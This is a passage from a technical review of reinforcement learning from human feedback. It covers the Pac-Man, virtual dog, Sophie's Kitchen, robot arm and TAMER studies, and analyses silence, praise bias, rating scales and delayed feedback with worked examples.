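To find out whether instructions matter, Cederborg and colleagues split the volunteers into two groups of 13, balanced for playing skill, amount of feedback and amount of positive feedback. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These volunteers were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. These volunteers were to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for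 serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the two videos again, mirrored left to right to look new.

Telling people that silence meant "good" lowered the scores to 447 and 371, about the same as the oracle's. Telling them it meant "bad" hardly changed the scores. Tiredness can't easily explain the drop, since both groups were judging the videos for the second time. More likely, people press "correct" less often when they can approve by staying silent, and an agent that ignores silence loses those approvals. However, if all the spread again came from differences between people, the gaps of 12 and 39 points between the groups would fall just short of statistical significance on both boards.

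The researchers also used the labels from the open-ended sessions to test whether the agent should ignore silence, count it as "right" or count it as "wrong". Counting it as "right" worked best, even for the group that had learned that silence meant "bad".

Reading silence as "good" may have helped the agent partly because the recorded moves were good, whatever the volunteers meant by saying nothing. Cederborg and colleagues tested this by replacing the trainer with a data set that called every recorded move good and another that called every move bad. The all-good labels did significantly better. A player who moves at random almost always dies in this game, while the experimenters won some of the recorded games, so the recorded moves were much better than random. Any rule that favors them over unrecorded moves will therefore help the agent. The researchers accept that this explains part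 of the result, and they call for tests on other tasks.

In the virtual dog task, a trainer's silence often meant that the action was wrong. Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by how often the trainer responded to correct and incorrect actions. In two studies with volunteers, 125 of 227 sessions were reward-focused, meaning that trainers usually praised correct actions and ignored incorrect ones. Another 93 were balanced, with feedback on most actions of both kinds. Only six were punishment-focused, with silence for correct actions and criticism for incorrect ones, and in the other three the trainer rarely responded to either.

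The researchers recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training communities, where withholding a treat is a standard way to discourage behavior. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused.

Their model of a trainer has three parameters. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she considers correct and μ₋ after one she considers incorrect. This gives

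P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | incorrect action) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

In an invented example, a reward-focused trainer has ε = 0.1, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, so she is silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. If the agent gave an action a 50% chance of being correct, her silence should lower that to 18%. With a punishment-focused trainer, whose μ values are swapped, silence should raise it to 82%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, the agent learns nothing from silence, and this is the assumption behind the standard oracle.

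Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance, while I-SABL infers it during training. Once explicit labels have shown which action is correct in some situations, the I-SABL agent can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct or incorrect actions there. It then uses that tendency to interpret silence in other situations.

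The study compared I-SABL with a version of SABL that assumed trainers used a balanced strategy and therefore ignored silence. Of the 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one agent. I-SABL reached a completely correct policy in significantly fewer steps. The two algorithms did not differ significantly in how long they took to get half or three-quarters of the policy right, probably because I-SABL first needs explicit feedback to work out the trainer's strategy. About three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, so the gain would probably be smaller with trainers whose feedback was more balanced. A fixed rule that silence means "good" would have misled the agent in most of these sessions.

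Newer simulated users can decide when to speak, but they don't necessarily decide as people would. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated and human users in a cooking simulation. The simulated users' remarks were about as long as people's, but they spoke to their assistant much more often. The researchers think this may be because the program has to reconsider so often whether to speak.

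### Ten volunteers and four ways to use their feedback

People also outdid an oracle in the 2018 Pac-Man experiment by Yu and colleagues. The volunteers trained agents while the agents were learning, instead of judging recordings, and could press a key to slow the game down while they commented.

Yu and colleagues give one example of what the oracle missed. It seldom recommended moving towards the ghost, whereas a person might occasionally do so to reach food sooner. The rest of their explanation closely follows that of Cederborg and colleagues, whom they cite, so their paper adds a second case more than independent support for the cause. The 50 human runs also came from only ten people.

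The volunteers' lead is more impressive because the agent here turned each approval into +10 for the approved action and −10 for all the others. A volunteer who liked two moves equally could show this only by approving them on different occasions.

The table shows how action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation ranked in the simulations and with people.

| Task | Trainer | L | C | Result |
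|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Oracle | 1 | 0.55 | Action biasing and control sharing ahead; the other two level with plain Q-learning |
| Pac-Man | Oracle | 0.01 | 0.8 | Very little difference |
| Pac-Man | People | 0.01, mostly early | Unknown | Action biasing and control sharing generally ahead |
| Pole balancing | Oracle | 0.01 | 0.8 | All four similar, and faster than Q-learning |
| Pole balancing | Oracle | 1 | 0.5 | All four worse than Q-learning; control sharing never settled |
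| Pole balancing | People | 0.01, mostly early | Unknown | All four similar, and slightly better than Q-learning |

The Pac-Man simulation that best reproduced the human ranking used an oracle that commented on every step and was barely more accurate than chance. The simulation with about as much feedback as the volunteers gave showed hardly any difference between the methods, so a researcher who had matched L to how often people gave feedback would have wrongly predicted that the choice of method didn't matter.

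Timing may explain this, since L describes how much feedback a trainer gives but not when. An oracle with L = 0.01 spreads its comments randomly over 30,000 games, and by the end of them the agent has learned most of the game on its own. The volunteers gave theirs at the start, when the agent knew least. Yu and colleagues compared the two schedules and found early advice far more efficient than advice spread over all of training.

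For pole balancing, the simulation with L = 0.01 and C = 0.8 did predict that the four methods would tie. Yu and colleagues attribute the tie under human trainers to the trainers' errors, because judging a continuously moving pole is tiring. That may be right, but the methods also tied when trained by an oracle that was right 80% of the time, so scarce feedback alone could explain the tie. People's errors might instead explain why their feedback improved so little on Q-learning.

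The interface may have affected those errors. Nobody can comment on 100 frames per episode, so when a volunteer stopped responding, the program kept repeating their last feedback. This spared people effort, but it could also have turned one mistake into a run of identical ones, a pattern the standard oracle doesn't simulate.

The ranking in any one experiment also depends on how the researchers convert feedback into numbers, as well as on the trainer. When Yu and colleagues raised the value of a label from 10 to 100 points in the simulated pole-balancing task, reward shaping and Q augmentation did much worse, even though the oracle made only a few errors.

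### A hundred pieces of advice for a robot arm

People did not have this lead when they gave action advice in a robot sorting task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) let human and artificial trainers each recommend up to 100 actions. A simulated robot arm with a camera had to sort six objects by shape and color from a central table onto two side tables. Its four actions were to grab an object, move left, move right and drop the object. Sorting all six took at least 18 actions and earned 3 points. Putting an object on the wrong table lost a point and ended the episode.

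Each agent first filled its memory with 1,000 actions, from which a neural network would learn. These actions were all random unless the agent had a trainer, in which case the last 100 followed the trainer's advice. The agent then trained by itself for 300 episodes. The artificial trainer was another agent that had already learned the task alone. The 11 human trainers were aged 16 to 24 and had little experience of artificial intelligence. The researchers explained the solution to them beforehand and set no time limit on each piece of advice.

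Over the 300 episodes, agents without a trainer earned a total of 370 points on average. The artificial trainer raised this to 607 and the human trainers to 590. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and Moreira and colleagues attributed it to people needing time to understand the set-up and react.

That test does not show that people and the artificial trainer are equally good. The published p-value matches a t-test with 300 episodes on each side, which suggests that the researchers compared episodes, not trainers. A test on so few trainers could easily miss a real difference.

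The individual results are more informative, and the researchers describe three human trainers as examples. Trainer 6 began with wrong advice, and the agent finished with 561 points. Trainer 8 gave almost perfect advice at the start, and the agent reached 630 points despite a drop some episodes later. Trainer 2's agent reached 604. The difference between trainers 6 and 8 is about four times the difference between the human and artificial averages. Even trainer 6's agent earned far more than the agents without a trainer, and all the agents behaved similarly by the end.

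This result is compatible with the explanation from Pac-Man. The arm picks up an object at random and each object belongs on one particular table, so there are few alternative solutions for a trainer to miss. A trainer who gives action advice also doesn't label the other actions as wrong. But the robot study differs from the Pac-Man experiments in too many ways to confirm the explanation. The artificial trainer may also have made mistakes, because it had learned the task from experience.

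### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Direct comparisons remain uncommon. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves. The paper's own experiment resembles the one by Cederborg and colleagues in that eight participants judged a fixed set of recorded movements, giving 100 ratings per task. They chose their own rating scales, which had 4 to 12 levels. Despite large differences between participants, the new method learned faster from their ratings than an older rating-based method did, as it had from simulated ratings.

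Other studies have found people more useful than the programs that replaced them. One of the methods tested in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) did much worse with a program's preferences than with people's. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents on users simulated by a language model, then tested the agents with five doctoral students in computer science. The agents tended to do better with the students, perhaps because the students treated them as collaborators. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it bears only loosely on feedback because the students were users, not trainers.

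Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, came closer to a direct comparison, although their only human trainer was one of the two authors. The agent had to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, some of them holes, and earned one point each time it reached the goal. Before the agent started, a trainer rated squares from very bad to very good. One oracle rated every square, and another rated only the holes and the goal, about 20% of the board. The human trainer, who could see the whole map, rated 10% in one condition and 5% in another.

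Over 10,000 episodes, the agent earned about 700 points without advice. It earned about 9,900 with either oracle and 9,768 with the human trainer's ratings of 10% of the squares. So a person who chose which squares to rate could almost match an oracle that rated ten times as many. This result is weak evidence about human error, because the trainer was the author, who knew the map and presumably got nearly every rating right.

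The experiment is better evidence about the effect of discounting advice. Dagenais and David attached an uncertainty between 0 and 0.8 to the advice, which made the agent give it less weight without making any of it wrong. At 0.4, the agent earned 6,121 points with the human trainer's ratings of 10% of the squares, more than the 5,216 it earned with the oracle that rated only the holes and the goal. At 0.8, it earned only 1,126 points with the human trainer's ratings, which was no longer significantly different, statistically, from the unadvised agent's score.

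## Praise outweighs criticism: the Sophie's Kitchen experiments

A trainer whose labels flip at random is as likely to reject a good move as to praise a bad one, but people may err more in one direction. In 2006, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who trained a simulated kitchen robot gave it more than twice as much praise as criticism, and did not always use the praise to judge what the robot had just done.

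### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to play a game in which they taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To finish, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 states, and the solution Thomaz (2006) gives in her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, takes 28 actions.

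Players could guide Sophie only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, with any value between −1 and 1. Sophie paused briefly after each action but did not wait for the player to respond. It learned by Q-learning, which treated the player's rewards the same as the game's own. The game deducted 0.04 points per step and 1 point for a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, which also ended the attempt. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone after training. All but one player succeeded in teaching it the task.

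On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that Sophie was earning more praise because she was improving.

A trainer who praises good moves and ignores bad ones, as many of the virtual dog's trainers did, can give much more praise than criticism without mislabeling anything. Players in Sophie's Kitchen gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. If nobody rewarded the same action twice, the averages imply that for every 100 actions, players praised about 54, criticized 23 and gave no reward for 23. The researchers did not report how many of the rewards were correct, so we can't tell whether the surplus of praise included praise for bad actions.

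Thomaz and Breazeal offer two explanations for the surplus of praise. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or players may have given up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect. After a negative reward, a Q-learning agent changes a number in its table but does nothing the player can see.

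### Praise for the next action

Players could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The learning algorithm ignored which object they chose, because the researchers had added the option only to find out what people wanted to communicate. The instructions described all rewards as feedback, so players should have attached these rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Eight players did so less than half the time. Many said in interviews that they had been pointing out what Sophie should use next.

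As a further check, the researchers looked for rewards that players gave to the empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Fifteen of the 18 players had given some. The researchers argued that such a reward, when positive, could only be guidance. This claim is slightly too strong, because Sophie returns to the shelf several times in a normal solution while the empty tray is still there, and a player may have been praising the return. But the players' interviews support the researchers' reading.

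Guidance of this kind misleads an agent that treats rewards as feedback on its past actions. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon down in a useless place, and the player praises the bowl to suggest picking it up. Q-learning credits the reward to putting the spoon down, so the agent receives a wrong label even though the player was right about the bowl. Such errors are systematic because they fall on whatever Sophie tends to do just before a player wants to give a hint.

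Many players used object rewards at first and then stopped, reporting that these "did not seem to be working". Players' overall feedback became more frequent during the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to decline. Several players said they gave more rewards once they realized the rewards were helping.

Later work tried to use feedback given before an action instead of treating it as noise. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) notes that people scold a child or a dog for what it seems about to do. It therefore redesigns TAMER, a method for learning from human feedback, to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. This could let a robot learn to avoid an accident without having one first.

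### Separate channels and an undo response

If people use one control for several purposes, a designer can give them several controls. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance, which players gave by right-clicking on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. The change significantly improved several measures of learning in a second user study.

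Players gave better guidance when they could see what Sophie was considering. In another version that Thomaz describes, Sophie looked at objects before choosing an action. Players who saw this cue gave more guidance than players who didn't when Sophie had many options, and less when it had few.

A third control, a button for motivating the agent, gave people a separate way to encourage it. Cederborg and colleagues report that in a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, this button made people less likely to encourage the agent through the feedback channel. The remaining feedback was closer to what the algorithm assumed, and the agent learned better. This supports the first explanation, that some of the surplus praise was encouragement.

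The undo response addressed the second explanation, that players stopped criticizing because Sophie seemed to ignore them. After a reward below −0.25, Sophie still updated its table as usual, but it also reversed its last action if it could. It put down what it had just picked up, or went back to where it had been. It could not undo actions that used one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl.

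Thomaz compared this version with the standard one by putting the game on the web, where 97 people played it.

| Average per player | Standard Sophie | Sophie with undo |
|---|---|---|
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 |
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

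All the differences except the one in the total number of actions (p = 0.095) were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which detect an effect in only one direction.

Thomaz and colleagues had hoped that an undo response would also balance praise and criticism. The comparison measured Sophie's learning, so it doesn't show whether players criticized more once they could see an effect, or whether they taught better. An agent that steps back after criticism will avoid some disasters even if its trainer behaves as before.

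The same "wrong" can also call for different responses. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent* (2007), argue that negative feedback concerns future actions as well as past ones. Sophie treated it as a request to go back. Leonardo, a humanoid robot in the same laboratory, treated "not quite" as a sign that the task was unfinished and that the teacher would lead it through the remaining steps. In Advise, a "wrong" can only lower the probability that the last action was the best one.

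### A trainer who is too generous

In this invented example, a trainer comments on every move an agent makes on the nine-square board. Half of the moves are good. She praises all of the good moves and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 100 labels, 50 are praise for good moves, 30 are praise for bad moves and 20 are criticism of bad moves. She is right 70% of the time, as often as the earlier trainer whose errors were random.

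Suppose first that the agent treats her labels as rewards, worth +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A good move earns 1. A bad move earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so even bad moves add to the agent's total. In the square below the goal, going north earns 1 and ends the game. Going west to the middle square earns 0.2, and coming back east earns 1. Each round trip therefore adds 1.2, and if later rewards count in full, the agent does best by going back and forth forever.

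The trainer with random errors doesn't create this trap. Her average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for a good move and −0.4 for a bad one, so a round trip earns zero on average.

One remedy is to make later rewards count for less by lowering the discount factor γ. Finishing at once is worth 1, while making one round trip before finishing is worth 0.2 + γ + γ². Finishing at once is worth more only if γ is below about 0.52. Sophie's γ was 0.75, which would be too high on this board, and a penalty of 0.04 per step would take little off the 1.2 points earned per round trip. With a low γ, however, the agent barely looks ahead and depends on the trainer to judge each step.

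Cederborg and colleagues give the general reason why people's feedback suits this kind of learner badly. For the totals to come out right, a trainer would have to penalize a move that creates a problem by more than all the praise the agent earns while solving it, and few people do this. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that people stop praising an agent that seems to have learned the task, which distorts the totals further. Griffith and colleagues saw endless loops when they converted feedback into reward, which shows that the problem also occurs in practice.

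Real trainers may be better than simulated ones at breaking such a loop. Someone who watches a robot walk back and forth will presumably stop praising it at some point, whereas a program that praises 60% of bad moves will keep doing so indefinitely. Nearly all of Sophie's players did succeed in teaching the task.

Policy shaping avoids the trap because it doesn't add up labels along a route. Praise for going east from the middle square affects only what the agent does in that square, so it can't compensate for the bad move that brought the agent there. But Advise still misjudges how reliable the generous trainer's labels are. Of her 80 "right" labels, 50 are for good moves, so "right" is correct only 62.5% of the time, while her "wrong" labels are always correct. An agent that assumes C = 0.7 estimates a 70% chance that a move is good after a single "right", which is too high, and a 30% chance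 after a single "wrong", when the true chance is zero.

No other single value of C would solve this. Setting C to 0.625 would be correct for praise but would give a criticized move a 37.5% chance of being good. It would discount the trainer's most reliable labels along with her least reliable ones.

Collecting more labels corrected random errors, but here it makes the agent more likely to mistake a bad move for a good one. The table shows how often this would happen after several labels for the same move, assuming the labels are independent.

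| Labels for a bad move | Random errors, majority decides | Generous trainer, majority decides | Generous trainer, one "wrong" decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 8% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% | 0.05% |
| 25 | Less than 2% | 85% | Almost 0% |

The last column shows what the agent could gain from knowing how the trainer errs. It would need two probabilities instead of one: that she praises a good move (here 1) and that she praises a bad one (here 0.6). She would then be a better trainer than the one with random errors, even though both are right 70% of the time. With a real person, the agent should not reject a move after a single "wrong", because people sometimes criticize good moves too, and one mistake would rule out a good move permanently.

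The damage this bias does to Advise depends on the version of the formula. The simpler version, which Cederborg and colleagues used, scores each move separately. After 50 labels, a bad move has on average ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and at C = 0.7 the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the move is good. The original version compares the moves with each other, so a bias that favours them all equally partly cancels out. With ten labels for each move, a good move has a surplus of ten "right" labels and a bad one a surplus of only two, which gives the good move almost 900 times the weight. This doesn't help if the agent has made the bad move 50 times and the good one only five, because the bad move then has a surplus of ten against the good move's five and gets about 70 times the weight.

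### Rating the same clips twice

Sophie's players could choose any reward between −1 and 1, while Advise accepts only "right" and "wrong". A finer scale might let a generous trainer show that she likes one move less than another, but it might also make her less consistent. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured this with 90 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2018 Pac-Man experiment.)

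The participants watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Nobody told them that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred.

People who answered "good" or "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. People who used numbers repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The 77.7% was not significantly different from the 76.3% for "good" or "bad".

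Two points is a generous margin on this scale, but numbers picked evenly at random would fall within it only about 40% of the time, while random choices of "good" or "bad" would match half the time. People tend to favor some numbers, which would raise the 40% figure. Even so, the numerical ratings don't look clearly less consistent than the two-answer ones.

Consistency in this sense is not the same as C, because a trainer who repeats all her mistakes agrees with herself 100% of the time, whatever her accuracy. If errors were random and independent, self-agreement would equal C² + (1 − C)², and the measured 76% would imply a C of about 0.86. But the measured figure also fits the generous trainer in the example, who is right only 70% of the time. She always agrees with herself on good moves and does so 52% of the time on bad ones, which gives 76% overall.

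Many people also changed their standards between the two sessions. Yu, Aronson and colleagues counted a participant as biased if her average rating moved by more than 0.5 on the numerical scale, or if her share of "good" answers moved by more than 0.05. By this definition, 48 people became more positive, 26 became more negative and 16 stayed about the same. The bias is measured against a person's own earlier ratings, so it doesn't show that she praised bad moves. Chance alone would also push some people over such low thresholds. Under a stricter statistical test, the change was significant for 15 of the 45 people who answered "good" or "bad" and 27 of the 45 who used numbers.

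The participants also differed from each other. The typical person who used numbers had a pattern of ratings significantly different from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for people who used "good" or "bad". If a trainer gives good moves a 9 and bad moves a 6, an algorithm that counts every rating above 5 as praise will treat both as praise.

The researchers' solution was an algorithm called STEADY, which sorts each person's ratings into a higher group, treated as positive, and a lower group, treated as negative. It then weights each rating according to where it falls in its group. To test STEADY, they trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's ratings and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, with scores that could range from −50 to 14. Agents that learned from numerical ratings through STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than those that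 learned from "good" and "bad", and 5.12 points higher than those that used the same numbers with 5 subtracted. Comparing each rating with the person's recent average, which adjusts for how generous they have lately been, did worst, at 6.07 points below STEADY.

The comparison with "good" and "bad" used two different groups of people. Everyone rated recordings, so the result doesn't cover trainers who react to an agent's progress. It does suggest that a finer scale can preserve distinctions that a two-way choice loses. STEADY can correct for a generous person as long as she rates bad moves lower than good ones. It could not help with the trainer on the nine-square board, because her "right" for a bad move looks the same as her "right" for a good one.

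## Feedback that arrives late: TAMER and real-time training

A person training an agent in real time needs a moment to see what it has done, judge it and press a key, and by then the agent may be doing something else. Griffith and colleagues left this problem to future work in 2013, but TAMER's designers had already proposed a way to handle it.

### Learning to predict the trainer

Knox and Stone (2008) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for people who can judge an agent's behavior but can't program it or demonstrate the task. The agent learns to predict the feedback the trainer would give each available action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It ignores the task's own rewards.

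The agent looks no further ahead than that because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. Such an agent would not go back and forth on the nine-square board to collect the generous trainer's praise.

The first task was Tetris, which has far too many board positions for a table with one entry each. The agent describes each placement of a piece by how it changes certain features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Each feature has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the changes multiplied by their weights. After each label, the agent corrects the weights:

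new weight = old weight + α × (label − prediction) × change in the feature

As an invented example, suppose that the number of holes is the only feature, its weight is 0 and α is 0.1. The trainer gives −1 to a placement that creates two holes. The agent had predicted 0, so the new weight is 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. It now predicts negative feedback for any placement that adds holes, including ones it has never tried. When the trainer is silent, the agent leaves the weight unchanged, since she may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

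Timing was easy in Tetris. The agent chose only the final position of each piece, less than once per second, so people had time to respond before the next placement. The agent applied each label to the placement people had just seen. The only drawback was that the agent could repeat a bad placement once before it processed the first criticism.

### Sharing a label among recent actions

Many tasks run too fast for a trainer to label each action separately. In Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must drive back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that slowing a simulation down may change the character of the task, and that nobody can slow down a real helicopter in flight. They extended TAMER to divide each label among several recent actions.

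The designer first chooses a probability distribution for the delay between an action and the feedback meant for it. Knox and Stone's example is a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which rises quickly and then tails off. They assume that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, citing a 1984 study by William Hockley of response times in visual search. The standard form of this gamma distribution puts about 16% of responses below 0.2 seconds, so a designer has to shift it or cut it off to fit that limit. Knox and Stone don't report fitting the distribution to Hockley's data. For Mountain Car they used a simpler one that makes every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely.

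When a label arrives, the agent calculates the probability that it was meant for each recent action. This probability is the action's credit, which equals the area under the curve for the period when that action was on screen:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

Suppose a Mountain Car trainer presses a key just as a step ends. That step covers the past 150 milliseconds and gets no credit, because she could not have responded to it yet. The step before it ran from 300 to 150 milliseconds ago. Only 100 of those milliseconds fall inside the 400-millisecond window, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the window and get 37.5% each.

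The agent then averages the features of these steps, weighted by their credit, and predicts the feedback for the average. It compares this prediction with the label and updates its weights as before:

x = sum of (credit × features) over the recent steps

new w = old w + α × (label − w · x) × x

Here w is the list of weights, and w · x is the prediction. Each step influences the update in proportion to its credit. Knox and Stone assume that every label targets a single action. They accept that this will sometimes be false, but expect this to do little harm because the credit is spread out.

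Spreading credit also gives some to the wrong actions. Those errors should mostly cancel out over many labels, unless the same actions keep following each other.

### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

Five experts in artificial intelligence and four people with no background in computer science used TAMER to train Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, cleared about 30 in Knox and Stone's tests after hundreds of games. The best Tetris programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but had learned nothing after 500 games. TAMER's advantage was speed. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

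Nineteen people used TAMER to train Mountain Car agents for three runs of 20 attempts each, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two runs with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well after three attempts and the other after 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the three-attempt version. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and then performed about as well as it did. The five best trainers' agents beat both versions throughout, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version.

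These results show that people can train an agent at this speed, but not how much accounting for delay helped, because Knox and Stone didn't test a Mountain Car agent that attached each label to its latest action. Such an agent might have done reasonably well, since a good policy keeps pushing the car in one direction for many steps, so a label that arrives a few steps late will usually be attached to another push in the same direction.

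### A perfect trainer who seems 70% accurate

In this invented example, an agent alternates between ten steps towards its goal and ten steps away from it. The trainer judges every step correctly, but her labels arrive three steps late. The agent assumes each label refers to the step it has just taken.

| Steps | Behavior | Labels as they arrive | Labels moved back three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Good | "Wrong", meant for the end of the previous bad run | "Right" |
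| 4–10 | Good | "Right" | "Right" |
| 11–13 | Bad | "Right", meant for steps 8–10 | "Wrong" |
| 14–20 | Bad | "Wrong" | "Wrong" |

Only 14 of the 20 labels match the step they land on, so the trainer appears to have a consistency (C) of 0.7, the same as the earlier trainers who made random errors or praised too much. All six errors fall in the three steps after a change in behavior. Collecting more labels won't correct them, because each time the agent repeats this cycle, it is praised for turning away from the goal and criticized for turning back.

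An agent that discounts her labels by setting C to 0.7 will be too unsure about the 14 correct ones and still lean toward the wrong answer on the other six. A label that is always correct carries one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, while a label that is wrong at random 30% of the time carries only about 0.12 bits. Treating her errors as random therefore loses almost nine-tenths of the information in her judgements, all of which the agent could recover by moving each label back three steps.

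The correction doesn't have to be exact. Moving the labels back two or four steps would make 90% of them correct. If the delay were equally likely to be two, three or four steps, moving every label back three would make about 93% correct.

The trainer's apparent accuracy also depends on the agent's behavior. If it switched between good and bad every 30 steps, she would seem 90% accurate, but if it switched every five steps, she would seem only 40% accurate. If it switched every three steps, every label would be wrong, and an agent that estimated C from its own rewards would learn to reverse them all. If each step were good or bad at random, her labels would seem worthless. An agent that estimates C early in training, when its behavior is most erratic and feedback would help it most, could therefore learn to treat a perfect trainer as unreliable.

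Moving labels back in time helps only when feedback is late. Players in Sophie's Kitchen gave hints about actions still to come, and moving those hints back would put them even further from the actions the players meant.

### Waiting for the pins to fall

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple sum of weighted features with a neural network, so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from screen images. They assumed that feedback could refer to anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, with every delay equally likely. The game ran at about 20 frames per second, so one label applied to about 76 frames.

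They also changed the update. TAMER compares the label with a single prediction for the weighted average of recent actions. Deep TAMER compares the label with the prediction for each action separately and weights each error by that action's credit:

loss = credit × (prediction for the action − label)²

Suppose two actions share the credit for a label of 1 equally, and the agent's predictions for them are 2 and 0. The average of the predictions is already 1, so TAMER changes neither. Deep TAMER moves both towards 1. Warnell and colleagues expected this to reflect trainers' intentions better, but they didn't test the change by itself.

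Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their trainers. Another nine people used the original TAMER, which failed to learn a useful policy, probably because its model was too simple for images.

Warnell and colleagues then had eight people train Deep TAMER agents with Knox and Stone's gamma distribution instead, and these agents did worse. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma curve gives about 1% of its credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the wider window gives them more than half. The groups were small and contained different people, but this explanation fits well with how the game works.

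A designer can't expect a delay taken from a study of reaction times to suit every task. A trainer who waits for the result may make better judgements, but her labels arrive later. A wide window can still match those labels to the right frames, but it also credits many irrelevant ones. This probably does little harm in Bowling, because few of a player's actions affect the score. In a game where every move matters, the same window would credit good and bad moves together.

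### Slowing the agent down

Another remedy is to give the trainer more time. A response that takes 0.8 seconds arrives five steps late in Mountain Car, but it would arrive within the same step if the agent spent two seconds on each action. An agent that always moved slowly would be tedious to train, so Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, designed a virtual dog that slows down when it is unsure what to do.

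The dog had to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room", and people trained it with rewards and punishments. It used SABL, the algorithm that Loftin and colleagues had developed, to estimate the probability p that each action was the best one. It then calculated its uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the dog is certain and highest when all actions seem equally likely. This set its speed:

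seconds per step = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10 (H − 0.5)))

The dog takes about 0.5 seconds per step when it is certain which action to take, about 1.8 seconds when two actions are equally likely, and almost exactly 2 seconds when four are.

Hockley's study also inspired these limits. Peng and colleagues cite average response times from it of 0.54 to 1.09 seconds, so at full speed even a typical quick response would arrive just after the next step had begun.

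The experiment used data from 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trained two dogs on the same three tasks. The dogs moved at a constant fast speed (0.5 seconds per step), a constant slow speed (2 seconds) or an adaptive speed, which the researchers explained to some participants but not to others.

The adaptive dog was a good compromise between the slow and fast dogs. People trained it in significantly less time than the slow dog, and it took significantly fewer actions than the fast one. It did not take significantly more actions than the slow dog or significantly more time than the fast dog, though the fast dog took the least time on two of the three tasks. The share of tasks that people taught successfully did not differ significantly between speeds.

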